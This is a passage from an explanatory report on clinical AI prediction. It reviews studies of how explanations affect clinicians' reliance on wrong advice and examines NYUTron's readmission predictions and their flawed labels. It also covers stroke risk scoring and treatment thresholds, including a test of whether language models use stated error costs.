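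The researchers deliberately biased some of the models that made the predictions. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that ordinary predictions with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while biased predictions without explanations lowered it by 11.3 points. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports that biased predictions with explanations still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points.

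These explanations were images that highlighted what the model had used, and they revealed the bias. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that used low bone density in patients over 80, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis. An explanation can therefore be faithful enough to reveal a fault that its reader still misses. Doctors did spot the asthma rule in the 1990s pneumonia project, but the rule was written in words, and they were deciding whether to use the model at all, not hurrying through a case.

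Written explanations have had mixed results. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study with clinical experts, found that written explanations led to severe overreliance, although they could help when combined with highlighted images. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study of 111 novice medical students, found that misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. Experienced physicians might do better because they have more knowledge to test an explanation against.

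The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. They left GPT-4's own mistakes in the output.

| Help from GPT-4 | Change in accuracy compared with no help | Wrong diagnoses followed |
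|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reading GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct its errors. This holds when the comparison is with radiologists who saw the list of five diagnoses, but those who saw no real explanation followed wrong diagnoses about as rarely as those who read the reasoning.

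Part of the 12-point gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it did not. One analysis that adjusted for this still found an advantage for the written reasoning. Another, limited to cases where the format did not change whether GPT-4 was right, found no significant advantage. At 80% accuracy, the reasoning was wrong in only four cases, so the 30% could have been quite different with another four.

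Even so, the trial is evidence that a longer or more detailed explanation does not always make wrong advice more persuasive. Step-by-step reasoning gives a radiologist claims to compare with the scan, which can be useful even if the reasoning does not faithfully describe how the model reached its diagnosis.

### Factor lists attached to wrong advice

The explanation closest to a list of risk factors appears in an experiment on choosing antidepressants. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues gave 220 US clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, descriptions of invented patients, some with a recommendation supposedly from a machine-learning model. One version of the recommendation listed four facts from the patient's history that had contributed to it.

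The researchers scored each choice of drug from 0 to 1 against the views of five experts. Clinicians averaged 0.357 without a recommendation.

| Explanation | Correct recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| An empty statement that the advice used diagnosis codes | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four facts from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

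With wrong recommendations, the list of facts had the lowest score, 0.262, and was the only explanation to score significantly below the 0.357 for no advice. This does not show that the list made bad advice more harmful, because its score did not differ significantly from the 0.298 for wrong advice without an explanation. The list also made almost no difference when the advice was correct.

*Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024) suggests the same. Participants agreed with the AI 72% of the time when it gave no explanation and 78% when it showed how much each feature mattered. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Each participant group saw only one wrong recommendation in five cases, which is too few to conclude much about errors.

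### Showing how the model did on similar cases

A hospital could tell clinicians how often the model has been right instead of explaining an estimate. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of doing this with 272 US adults recruited online, who were not clinicians. Participants guessed whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. Everyone except a control group had help from an AI that was right in 32 of the 40 cases.

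One group saw the AI's accuracy on similar people. To calculate this, the researchers trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to separate cases the AI got right from those it got wrong. The tree sorted people into small subgroups, and the display showed the AI's accuracy for the matching subgroup, such as 82.5%, beside its overall accuracy of 80%.

| What participants saw | Share of correct answers |
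|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer only | 79.0% |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Answer and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |
| Answer and the AI's confidence | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone. People shown similar cases did 2.5 percentage points better than those shown only the AI's answer, but the standard error was about 1.7, so the difference could be due to chance.

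The researchers also set up the displays to show a correctly low figure for four of the AI's eight mistakes and a misleadingly high figure for the other four. When the figure was low, the similar-case display cut people's odds of following the wrong answer by 45%. When it was high, the same display raised those odds by 88%, and the confidence display nearly tripled them. As with CORA's citations, people used the extra information sensibly and did worse when it was wrong.

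In September 2026, the same researchers and a colleague from a medical centre applied these results to physicians in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, although neither paper tested physicians. Its abstract describes the similar-case figure as "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". The original results do not support this, because in those cases people who saw the figure followed wrong advice more often than people who saw only the AI's answer. They followed it slightly less often than people who saw the confidence score, but that difference was not significant.

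For a risk estimate, the similar-case display would have to show calibration. Mrs Doyle's nurse might read that, for 100 past patients like her, the model's average estimate was 28%, and that 45 of them came back. That would be a useful warning, although with only 100 patients the true rate could easily be as low as 35% or as high as 55%. The display would not help if the model had wrongly recorded that a nurse was going to visit, because the hospital would then be comparing Mrs Doyle with patients who did get visits.

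### A wrong risk estimate with a plausible list

The 57-point drop in resistance in the CORA experiment does not indicate how large any effect would be with risk estimates. A dermatology question has one correct answer, while a patient with a 54% risk of returning to hospital may or may not return. A cited passage is also meant to be evidence for an answer, whereas a factor list is meant to show where an estimate came from.

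Factor lists could probably mislead physicians in the same way, because nearly every list resembles a passage that covers the right disease but does not settle the question. The 82-year-old woman in PRISM's stroke example had the same list whether the base rate made her estimate 6.5% or 41%. A doctor who checked her age, blood pressure, smoking and heart disease would find every row correct. The doctor might feel that 6.5% is low for such a patient, but that doubt would come from their own knowledge rather than the list.

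The flaw in Mrs Doyle's 28% readmission estimate is easier to spot, because her note contradicts the statement that a nurse will visit. Clinicians can catch such errors if they check the note. In a 2026 trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, 6.5% of the model's responses contained clinically significant hallucinations, and the cardiologists overseeing it usually identified them. However, an explanation may make readers less likely to check the source. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 online participants AI verdicts on factual claims and let them click through to the source documents. The participants relied heavily on the documents, but used them less when they also had a written explanation.

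On this evidence, a wrong estimate will make some clinicians abandon a correct decision even without a list. Adding a plausible list will probably make a few more do so, but the evidence for this is weaker because CORA's figures are correlational, the effect of the antidepressant list on wrong advice was not significant, and step-by-step reasoning did not make radiologists noticeably more likely to follow GPT-4's mistakes. A list is most likely to help when it contains a false statement that the clinician can check quickly, and least likely when the facts are right but the base rate is wrong.

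### An experiment that would test it

Chanda and colleagues propose varying the correctness of the answer and the quality of the evidence separately. The same design would work for predicting readmission. Discharge nurses and doctors would read a real, anonymised note, estimate the patient's risk and decide whether to book a home visit. They would then see a model's estimate and make a final decision.

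A computer would randomly choose whether the estimate was right or wrong and, separately, whether it came alone, with a plausible list of contributing factors, or with a senseless list. The insulin-dosing study *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* shows how to make the senseless list. It shuffled the contributions among the factors, had experts check that the result was not accidentally reasonable, and did not tell the doctors. Another group should reconsider each patient without an estimate, to measure the effect of a second look.

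The researchers would have to define a wrong estimate without using the patient's outcome, because whether one patient returns is little evidence of whether a probability was right. They could start with a model whose calibration they had checked and a rule that everyone at 30% or above gets a visit. An estimate would then count as wrong if a planted error had moved it across the 30% line, as the two mistakes in Mrs Doyle's summaries did when they changed 54% to 28%. Some errors should be in the facts, where the note contradicts the list, and others in the base rate, without such a contradiction.

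Such an experiment would need to be much larger than CORA's. Detecting a fall in relative self-reliance from 65% to 50% takes about 170 decisions per group in which the clinician was right at first and the estimate was wrong. If a third of the estimates were wrong and clinicians were right at first 70% of the time, each group would need about 730 decisions in total. Comparing the bare estimate with the plausible list would then take roughly 75 clinicians judging 20 patients each, and somewhat more clinicians in practice because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

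The hospital would then have to weigh any harm against any benefit. Suppose the list made clinicians 10 percentage points more likely to adopt a correct estimate when their own decision was wrong, and 20 points less likely to resist a wrong estimate when their own decision was correct. It would improve decisions overall only if the first situation occurred more than twice as often as the second. In the CORA experiment, the ratio was 171 to 48, so such a list would have improved decisions overall. It might still have done more harm than good if a missed visit did far more harm than an unnecessary one and most of the wrong estimates were too low.

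## NYUTron: predicting readmission in a working hospital

NYUTron predicted readmissions in a working hospital system, as doctors signed their discharge notes, whereas the experiments on clinicians' decisions used written cases and the tests of PRISM used old records. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that gave doctors a prediction without an explanation, so any case for trusting it has to rest on how well it predicted.

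### Training on the hospital's own notes

The model was trained in two stages. The first used 7.25 million notes that staff at NYU Langone had written about 387,144 patients between 2011 and 2020. Software hid 15% of the words and word fragments, and the model learned to fill them in. NYUTron has 109 million weights, thousands of times fewer than DeepSeek-R1, and it cannot hold a conversation.

The researchers then put a classifier in place of the part of the model that filled in words. They fine-tuned the model on discharge notes, each labelled by whether the patient had a new admission note within 30 days. They had 506,740 labelled notes and kept some for testing.

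NYUTron's AUROC was 0.799 on notes from June to December 2021, after the training period. This was about 0.05 higher than that of a conventional model using LACE, a standard readmission score based on length of stay, emergency admission, other illnesses and recent emergency visits. NYUTron reached 0.841 on notes from the same years as its training data, so testing only on those notes would have overestimated its performance on later ones.

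NYUTron's input is limited to 512 tokens (words or parts of words) per note, or about 400 words. The average discharge note in the later live test had about 1,180 words, so the input covered roughly a third of it, presumably the beginning. If Mrs Doyle's doctor wrote about her tablets and the visiting nurse near the end, neither fact would have been in the input. A factor list drawn from the whole note could still cite both and look sensible, but it would be unfaithful because neither fact could have affected the prediction.

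### Six physicians and twenty patients

Jiang and colleagues asked six physicians to predict from 20 discharge summaries whether each patient would be readmitted within 30 days. Eleven patients were readmitted. The median physician identified half of them, and NYUTron identified nine. Both the median physician and NYUTron wrongly flagged one of the nine patients who were not readmitted. Fox's *NYU Langone Health LLM can predict hospital readmissions* reported "accuracy" scores of 77.8% for the model and 62.8% for the physicians, but these are F1 scores.

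Twenty patients are too few to establish that the model is better than doctors. These doctors were also not typical, because three were neurosurgeons, two were training in neurosurgery and one was training in intensive care. The researchers had set NYUTron's cut-off to catch at least 80% of patients who returned. The doctors had no such target, so they may have answered yes only when they thought a return was more likely than not.

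### Four months of live predictions

From January to April 2022, NYUTron scored every discharge note when the doctor signed it, with an AUROC of 0.787. The published precision and recall are enough to calculate how many patients it flagged.

| | Discharges | Returned within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | about 13,080 | 2,692 (20.6%) |
| Not flagged | about 16,200 | 579 (3.6%) |
| All | 29,286 | 3,271 (11.2%) |

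Patients the model flagged were nearly six times as likely to return to hospital as the others, but four out of five flagged patients did not return. With a cut-off of 7% predicted probability, the model flagged 45% of all discharges, or about 13,000 people in four months, and missed 579 returns. A hospital that could not visit that many people would need a higher cut-off and would miss more returns.

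Jiang and colleagues describe NYUTron as well calibrated. But they divided every estimate by the largest one before drawing the calibration curve, so the curve does not directly test the model's original estimates.

After each prediction, the system stored the result and emailed the doctor who had signed the note. The paper describes a single prediction and mentions no reasons for it. NYU Langone Health's *NYUTron Designed to Smooth Hospital Operations for Better Patient Care* says that programs like NYUTron can alert staff to "factors that might lead to readmission", but the published design includes no way to show a doctor those factors. The prediction could also come too late, because doctors may write the note after the patient has left, as Craig and colleagues found in Florida.

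The trial measured how accurate the predictions were but did not test whether they helped anyone. It had no comparison group and no planned response to a high score. The researchers say that the "ultimate validation" must come from randomised trials.

### Uneven performance

NYUTron's overall AUROC does not show how much its performance varied between departments. In the 2021 test, its AUROC was 0.901 in neurology but only 0.680 in internal medicine, and 0.638 among internal medicine's cancer patients. Its performance also fell with each decade of patient age above 40. Performance differed mildly across the five largest racial groups and was best for Chinese patients and worst for Black patients.

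Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, studied the problem in ClinicLLM, a language model trained only on notes from one unnamed hospital system. It predicted readmission less well at hospitals with fewer training examples, and for patients who were older, had many illnesses, or had public or unrecorded insurance. Fine-tuning the model separately for each hospital raised the AUROC by 0.25% to 11.74%, and helped most where data were scarce.

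Mrs Doyle is 79, has three chronic conditions and would probably be on Medicare, so she belongs to all three of the patient groups for which the model performs worse. Part of the drop may be unavoidable. Age and illness help a model tell a healthy 30-year-old from a frail 80-year-old, but they help much less when everyone is old and ill. Whatever the cause, her doctor should not rely on the average of 0.80 for the whole hospital system.

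NYUTron also needed retraining to work elsewhere. After fine-tuning on 42,180 intensive care notes from Boston, it reached an AUROC of 0.670 on patients there, better than a comparable medical model's 0.632 but far below its results in New York.

### NYUTron since the trial

Accounts differ on how far the hospital system adopted the readmission model. Fox wrote in June 2023 that three hospitals had deployed it but that it was still in testing. An undated article by NYU Langone Health describes it as "currently in use". There appears to be no public account from 2026 of whether it is still in use.

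In February 2026, NYU's student newspaper reported a newer use of NYUTron, as part of a tool that predicts which patients will need a nursing facility after leaving hospital (Washington Square News, 2026). A chatbot first writes a short summary of the admission note, covering details such as the patient's living situation and cognitive state, and the prediction model uses that summary to make its prediction.

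According to NYU Langone Health, the best of nine models tested correctly predicted the discharge destination of 88% of patients. About 15% of the health system's inpatients go to a nursing facility, so if the test group had the same mix, predicting "home" for everyone would have been right about 85% of the time.

The tool is now an option in the hospital's records system. Staff can read the summary next to the prediction, and William Small, one of its developers, says this gives them "more nuance about whether to trust the information or not". The summary is a better guide to the basis for a prediction than reasons written afterwards, because it is the text the model used. However, it does not show which parts of the text affected the prediction, and staff would have to open the full note to see what it omits.

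### Do hospitals still need to train their own models?

Published comparisons disagree. The October 2025 revision of ClinicRealm, the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, favours direct prompting for notes. o3-mini-high and DeepSeek-V3 scored high, and Gemma-3-4B, which is small enough for a hospital to run itself, reached 0.852 without training on local patients. GPT-4o scored 0.759, the same as the fine-tuned GatorTron. The standard deviations of these scores are about three to six points, so small gaps between models mean little.

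The NYUTron team built a test of five tasks from 668,331 of its own hospital's notes (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*). Without fine-tuning, both general and medical models scored between 0.366 and 0.717 on four of the tasks, including readmission. The team also trained a new family of models, Lang1, on a mixture of hospital notes and internet text. After fine-tuning, a Lang1 model with one billion weights beat fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size.

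These results need not conflict, because each may hold only for notes like those used to test it. ClinicRealm used a research database from one Boston hospital, while Lang1's developers tested their own model mainly on notes from the health system that had supplied its training data.

On tabular records, language models and conventional models perform more similarly than ClinicRealm suggests. *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (Gao, Wolpin and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on EHRSHOT, a public set of hospital records. The simplest method counted how often each of 388 categories of diagnosis and drug appeared in a patient's record, separately for the past year and earlier years, and trained a conventional model on the counts. In another method, a language model summarized the table and a trained classifier made predictions from the summary.

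| Method | AUROC for 30-day readmission |
|---|---|
| Language model's summary plus trained classifier | 0.776 |
| Counts of diagnoses and drugs | 0.741 |
| CLMBR, a model pretrained on sequences of medical codes | 0.696 |

The language model method predicted readmission better than the counting method, but the counting method did better on five of the eight outcomes tested. Both methods learned from local patients' outcomes, so neither result supports using a chatbot without that training.

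In a more recent test, performance differed more between hospitals than between full and trimmed notes. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) reports an AUROC for readmission of 0.80 on one hospital's inpatients and 0.71 on MIMIC-III, and trimming the notes changed neither figure by more than half a point. All of these comparisons predate the strongest models of late 2026, so prompting may now work better than they suggest. A hospital can check this by running both kinds of model on last year's discharges.

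### Returns that are not failures, and failures that are not returns

A model can predict readmission accurately and still be a poor guide to care, because readmission is an imperfect sign that something went wrong. NYUTron's label included any new admission, even planned ones such as those for chemotherapy.

The effect was visible when physicians reviewed 100 patients who had returned after the live trial. NYUTron had given an average risk of 82% to the 39 patients whose return was planned, compared with 32% for the 61 whose return was unplanned. The paper's main text describes the 100 cases as randomly sampled, but its methods section says they were the ten highest-scored and ten lowest-scored in each of five departments, which exaggerates the gap between the two averages.

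If the 50 low-scored patients averaged about 8%, just above the cut-off, the averages imply that roughly 33 of the 50 high-scored patients were people the hospital already expected back. A hospital that sent nurses to the highest-scored patients first would therefore make many of its visits to people in this group. The reviewers judged 27 of the 100 readmissions preventable, but because of how the researchers chose the cases, this share can't be generalized to all readmissions.

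Deaths cause the opposite error. If Mrs Doyle dies at home ten days after discharge, her label in NYUTron's data is "not readmitted", the same as for someone who recovered. Suppose that of 100 very frail patients, 30 return and 20 die at home first, while of 100 stronger patients, 35 return and 2 die. A perfectly calibrated model would predict a readmission risk of 30% for the frail patients and 35% for the stronger ones, so the stronger ones would get the nurse. Jiang and colleagues left out palliative care, which removes some of these deaths but not those of frail patients on other wards.

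Patients who cannot get care also look healthy in the data, because someone who stays at home for lack of insurance or transport counts as not readmitted. Under NYUTron's label, patients who go to a different hospital system count as not readmitted too.

The best-known evidence of this kind of error comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which examined software that chose patients for extra help by predicting their future healthcare spending. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the software underestimated Black patients' needs. Correcting this would have raised the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. A model trained on hospital use, like NYUTron, can fail in the same way, though nobody has shown an error of that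 size in NYUTron.

### Wording, penalties and missed visits

Notes also record doctors' attitudes. In *Negative Patient Descriptors*, Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022) searched 40,113 notes from a Chicago medical centre for words such as "noncompliant" and "agitated". After adjustment for other differences, Black patients had 2.54 times White patients' odds of having at least one such word in their notes.

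A model trained on notes could learn to associate these words with a higher or lower risk of readmission. The study did not test any prediction model, so the effect on readmission estimates is unknown. A hospital could measure it by changing "refused a visiting nurse" to "preferred not to have a visiting nurse" in Mrs Doyle's note and comparing the model's estimates for the two versions.

Money influences which outcome hospitals choose to predict. Medicare cuts payments to hospitals with too many unplanned readmissions within 30 days, which gives them a financial reason to prevent returns within that period but not after it. Jiang and colleagues report that 82% of the unplanned returns their physicians reviewed would have counted towards a penalty. Researchers had been trying to predict 30-day readmission since the 1980s, long before the penalty existed, so it is not the only reason for the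 choice.

Researchers disagree about whether the penalties have caused deaths. Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues (2018) reported in *JAMA* that deaths within 30 days of discharge rose among Medicare patients with heart failure and pneumonia after the government announced the programme. The increase was mainly among patients who had not returned to hospital, which would be expected if hospitals were turning sick people away. Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018) found in *JAMA Network Open* that the rise had begun before the programme and did not speed up afterwards. Both studies followed trends over time without a randomised comparison, so the question remains open, but hospitals have good reason to count deaths alongside readmissions.

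A patient with a low score may also miss out on follow-up. Jiang and colleagues suggest phoning low-risk patients and taking care not to send high-risk patients home too early. If a hospital had given the low-risk group no follow-up, the 579 patients whose readmission NYUTron missed would have returned without any extra help. No study of NYUTron has measured this harm, because the trial did not change anyone's care.

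Effective follow-up also causes a problem when the hospital retrains the model. If visits keep patients like Mrs Doyle at home, the new data will show that such patients rarely return. The retrained model may then give them lower scores, as the pneumonia model did for patients with asthma, and the hospital may stop the visits.

A faithful factor list would expose some of these problems but not others.

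| Problem | What the list could show | A more direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Planned returns | Scheduled treatment among the main factors | Remove planned returns from the outcome |
| Deaths at home | Nothing | Count deaths and returns together |
| Poor access to care | Perhaps a missed appointment or lack of insurance lowering the estimate | Compare scores with a direct measure of illness |
| Biased wording | The word itself, if the list quotes the note | Reword the note and compare estimates |
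| Payment penalties | Nothing | Ask why the hospital chose this outcome |
| Withheld follow-up | Nothing | Track what happens to low-scored patients |

Gao and colleagues' factor chart may contain an example of the first row. Cancers and antihistamines were among the most important factors for readmission, and Gao and colleagues attribute this to chronic illness and frequent medication. But hospitals also give antihistamines before some cancer infusions, so the model may partly have been identifying patients whose next treatment was already booked.

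A list can also hide biased wording. PRISM might summarize "noncompliant" as "difficulty following treatment", and a reader would not know that the original word had influenced the summary.

### Should validation replace explanation?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that hospitals should base their trust in a model on thorough testing and not require an explanation for each prediction. They accept that explanations can help developers find faults, but they object to using them to reassure a clinician about one patient.

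Their argument starts from the limits of explanations. A heat map may highlight part of an X-ray without showing what in that area mattered, and the reader tends to assume that the model used what a doctor would have used. Factor lists have a similar limit, since PRISM's contributions do not justify its base rate. But an explanation can still expose an error that no hospital-wide AUROC would reveal, such as the nurse's visit wrongly listed for Mrs Doyle.

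They also point out that most explanations are after-the-fact approximations with their own errors, so a clinician has to trust both the model and the explanation. The evidence on stated reasons and surrogate equations supports this. Rudin had already drawn a different conclusion in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019). If the model is a short sum or a set of curves, like Hegselmann and colleagues' intensive care model, it needs no separate explanation that could be wrong. A language model that reads free text cannot yet be inspected this directly.

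Another premise is that explanations can make people less alert to a model's mistakes. The experiments on clinicians only partly support this, because clinicians often followed wrong advice even when it came without an explanation.

The next part of the argument is that models are like medicines. Doctors prescribe some drugs, such as paracetamol, without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown that they do. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a model's performance can vary between hospitals and over time, while a tablet's contents stay the same. NYUTron's AUROC fell from 0.841 to about 0.80 when the researchers moved from old notes to later ones, and to 0.67 in Boston even after retraining. Models therefore have to be validated locally and repeatedly, which costs far more than a single trial.

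Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2022) defend explanation in *Machine learning in medicine: should the pursuit of enhanced interpretability be abandoned?* One of their arguments is that biases are easier to find and reduce in a model that people can interpret. The pneumonia project supports this. If the researchers had compared the models on accuracy alone, they would have favoured the neural networks and missed the asthma rule.

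The asthma example is consistent with Ghassemi and colleagues' position if validation means measuring what happens to patients when a hospital uses the model. But a trial that sent asthmatics home based on the model's predictions would have revealed the fault only by harming some of them, and reading the rule was safer and quicker. Testing NYUTron against the readmission label could not have shown that the label was flawed. Physicians reading individual cases found that many high scores belonged to planned returns.

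Hospitals should still base the decision to use a model on validation, because a list of factors cannot show how often the estimates are right or whether acting on them helps. Explanations are most useful before validation, when developers are looking for faults, and afterwards, when a clinician can check a stated fact against the note.

NYU Langone has registered a study of its nursing-facility tool (NCT07746648). According to Tundra Space's *AI SNF Discharge Quality Improvement Project*, staff will see a risk level of high, intermediate or low and can hover over it to read an AI-written summary, while the control condition hides the risk column. The planned enrolment is 30, and recruitment had not begun in August 2026. If hiding the column also removes the summary, the study would need a third group that sees only the risk level to separate the effect of the prediction from that of the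 summary.

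## Stroke estimates that decide treatment

A wrong stroke estimate can do more harm than a wrong readmission estimate, which may send a nurse to someone who didn't need a visit. It can put a patient on a drug that causes bleeding, or leave a patient without a drug that would have prevented a stroke. The risk is most direct in atrial fibrillation, which causes strokes through clots that form in the heart. Anticoagulants, or blood thinners, make clots less likely but bleeding more likely, including bleeding inside the skull.

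According to the European Society of Cardiology's *2024 ESC Guidelines*, warfarin and similar drugs cut the risk of stroke by 64% compared with placebo or no treatment. Newer drugs called direct oral anticoagulants, such as apixaban, cause about half as much bleeding inside the skull as warfarin does. Doctors use a points score to help decide who should take these drugs.

### The CHA₂DS₂-VASc score

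The letters of CHA₂DS₂-VASc stand for its items, and a subscript 2 marks an item worth two points. The table shows the score for Mr Hale, the invented 74-year-old with atrial fibrillation and high blood pressure.

| Item | Points | Mr Hale |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic heart failure | 1 | 0 |
| High blood pressure | 1 | 1 |
| Age 75 or over | 2 | 0 |
| Diabetes | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier stroke, mini-stroke or clot in an artery | 2 | 0 |
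| Vascular disease, such as an earlier heart attack | 1 | 0 |
| Age 65 to 74 | 1 | 1 |
| Female sex (older version only) | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 2 |

In 2024, the European Society of Cardiology dropped the point for female sex and renamed the score CHA₂DS₂-VA. The society recommends an anticoagulant for patients who score 2 or more, including Mr Hale, and tells doctors to consider one for those who score 1. It argues that the added stroke risk from being female depends on age, and that the extra point complicates practice and leaves out non-binary and transgender people.

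The change matters less than it seems, because earlier guidelines already set the cut-offs for women one point higher. American Family Physician's *Management of Atrial Fibrillation* summarises US guidance under which doctors could consider treatment at a score of 1 for men and 2 for women. The two versions also rank patients about equally well. *Stroke risk stratifications according to CHA2DS2-VASc vs. CHA2DS2-VA* found AUROCs of 0.641 and 0.636 for predicting clots in a registry of 21,260 patients.

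Some researchers still object. The review *Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation* argues that women with the condition have more strokes than men after accounting for other risk factors, and that doctors undertreat them. In *Clinical implications of the recalibrated CHA₂DS₂-VA score for women after ischemic stroke*, 11 of 81 women who had a stroke scored 1 or less on the new version, compared with 1 of 80 men. But those 11 women would have scored at most 2 on the old version, where the US guidance also left the treatment decision open. This is stronger evidence that both versions miss some women than that the new version is worse.

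US practice has not followed the European change. According to the American College of Cardiology's *ACC/AHA Guideline Focuses on Diagnosis, Management of AFib* (2024), the 2023 US guideline lets doctors use other scores and consider additional risk factors. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026) reports that performance measures based on that guideline call for doctors to record a validated stroke score every year.

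Software could easily combine the old score with the new cut-off. A 66-year-old woman with no other risk factors scores 2 on the old version and 1 on the new. A program that used the old score and recommended an anticoagulant for everyone at 2 or above would recommend one for her, whereas under the European guideline her doctor need only consider it.

### Where the treatment threshold comes from

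A treatment threshold is the risk above which treating a patient does more good than harm. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, give the standard formula:

threshold = harm / (harm + benefit)

Harm is what a patient loses from unneeded treatment, and benefit is what a patient gains from needed treatment. The threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%, if missing a case is 20 times as bad as treating someone needlessly, and 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad.

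For anticoagulants, the calculation has to allow for strokes that the drug fails to prevent. Suppose a drug prevents two-thirds of strokes and causes one extra serious bleed a year for every 200 people who take it. If a patient considers a stroke and a bleed equally bad, the drug's benefit equals its harm at an untreated stroke risk of 0.75% a year, because two-thirds of 0.75% is 0.5%, which matches the added risk of a bleed. If the patient considers a stroke twice as bad, the threshold falls to about 0.38%.

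Most stroke scores for atrial fibrillation use a stroke risk of 0.6% to 1.0% a year as the threshold for starting an anticoagulant, according to the European Society of Cardiology. The threshold depends on the drug. *Moving the tipping point* (2010) put it at 1.7% for warfarin, while *Estimating the Stroke Risk Threshold for Initiating Non-Vitamin K Antagonist Oral Anticoagulation* put it at 0.65% for the newer drugs.

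The second of these studies simulated patients over 20 years and counted quality-adjusted life years, in which a year of full health counts as one. Treatment gained 1.00 for a patient with a yearly stroke risk of 3% and 0.13 at a risk of 1%, but lost 0.01 at 0.4%. An error that moves a patient just across the threshold therefore changes the prescription but changes expected health little. Failing to treat a patient at 3% loses 100 times as many quality-adjusted life years as needlessly treating one at 0.4%. These are averages, and a patient treated needlessly can still die from a bleed caused by the treatment.

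Published estimates of the yearly stroke risk at a score of 2 differ. Shah and colleagues applied different published stroke rates to 33,434 people with newly diagnosed atrial fibrillation. The best cut-off for warfarin ranged from 0 to 3 or more, depending on which rates they used, according to Physician's Weekly. PRISM had the same problem with its base rate. I.M. Matters' *Benefit of anticoagulation for stroke prevention may vary in patients with afib* (2018) reports that an editorial on Shah's study called the cut-off a starting point for assessing each patient.

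### One wrong fact

Suppose software reads Mr Hale's latest blood pressure, 128/76, and records that he does not have high blood pressure. The reading is normal only because he takes blood pressure tablets, and the European definition gives the point for high blood pressure to anyone on such treatment. The error lowers his score from 2 to 1 and changes the advice from prescribing an anticoagulant to considering one.

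A larger error may not change the recommendation. If Mr Hale had also had a mini-stroke, his correct score would be 4. Missing the mini-stroke would lower his score to 2, but the recommendation would be the same.

A correct score can also go out of date. Healio's *Stroke risk in AF may increase more in certain groups* (2019) describes a study in which 24.5% of patients who started below the threshold for recommending treatment reached it within a year. Software that copies last year's score into this year's record would miss these patients.

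Estimating the probability directly would not avoid the problem. A risk of 0.65% a year is about 3.2% over five years, and language models often give answers in steps of five percentage points. A model that gives no answers between 0% and 5% cannot reliably classify a patient's risk as above or below 3.2%.

### Telling a model which mistake is worse

A hospital could tell a language model how bad each kind of mistake is and ask for a decision instead of a probability. Liu and colleagues tested whether models can use that information, though for diabetes rather than stroke. Four open-weight models, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 in two sizes each, classified 768 women in a public dataset as being at high or low risk of developing diabetes within five years.

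The researchers worded the instruction in three ways and used 11 ratios for how bad a missed case was compared with a false alarm, from 20 times as bad to one-twentieth as bad. By the threshold formula, a model should call a woman high-risk if her estimated risk is above 4.8% when a missed case is 20 times as bad, and only if it is above 95% when a false alarm is 20 times as bad.

The main test raised the weight given to one type of error, missed cases or false alarms, from 2 to 20 times the weight given to the other. More weight on missed cases should push answers towards "high", and more weight on false alarms should push them towards "low". Answers moved in both expected directions for only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording. These were the two larger models with the original wording, and both failed when the researchers rephrased it. With one rewording, Qwen-2.5-32B became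 less likely to answer "high" when missed cases were given more weight.

The models had the information they needed in their internal activations. A simple classifier using those activations ranked the women's risk as well as conventional models do, with an AUROC of about 0.83, and another could identify which mistake was worse according to the prompt. The models mostly failed to combine these two pieces of information correctly in their answers.

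Without any stated costs, each model still made its own trade-off between the two mistakes.

| Model | Women who developed diabetes, rated high | Other women, rated high |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 98% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 51% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 95% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93% | 53% |

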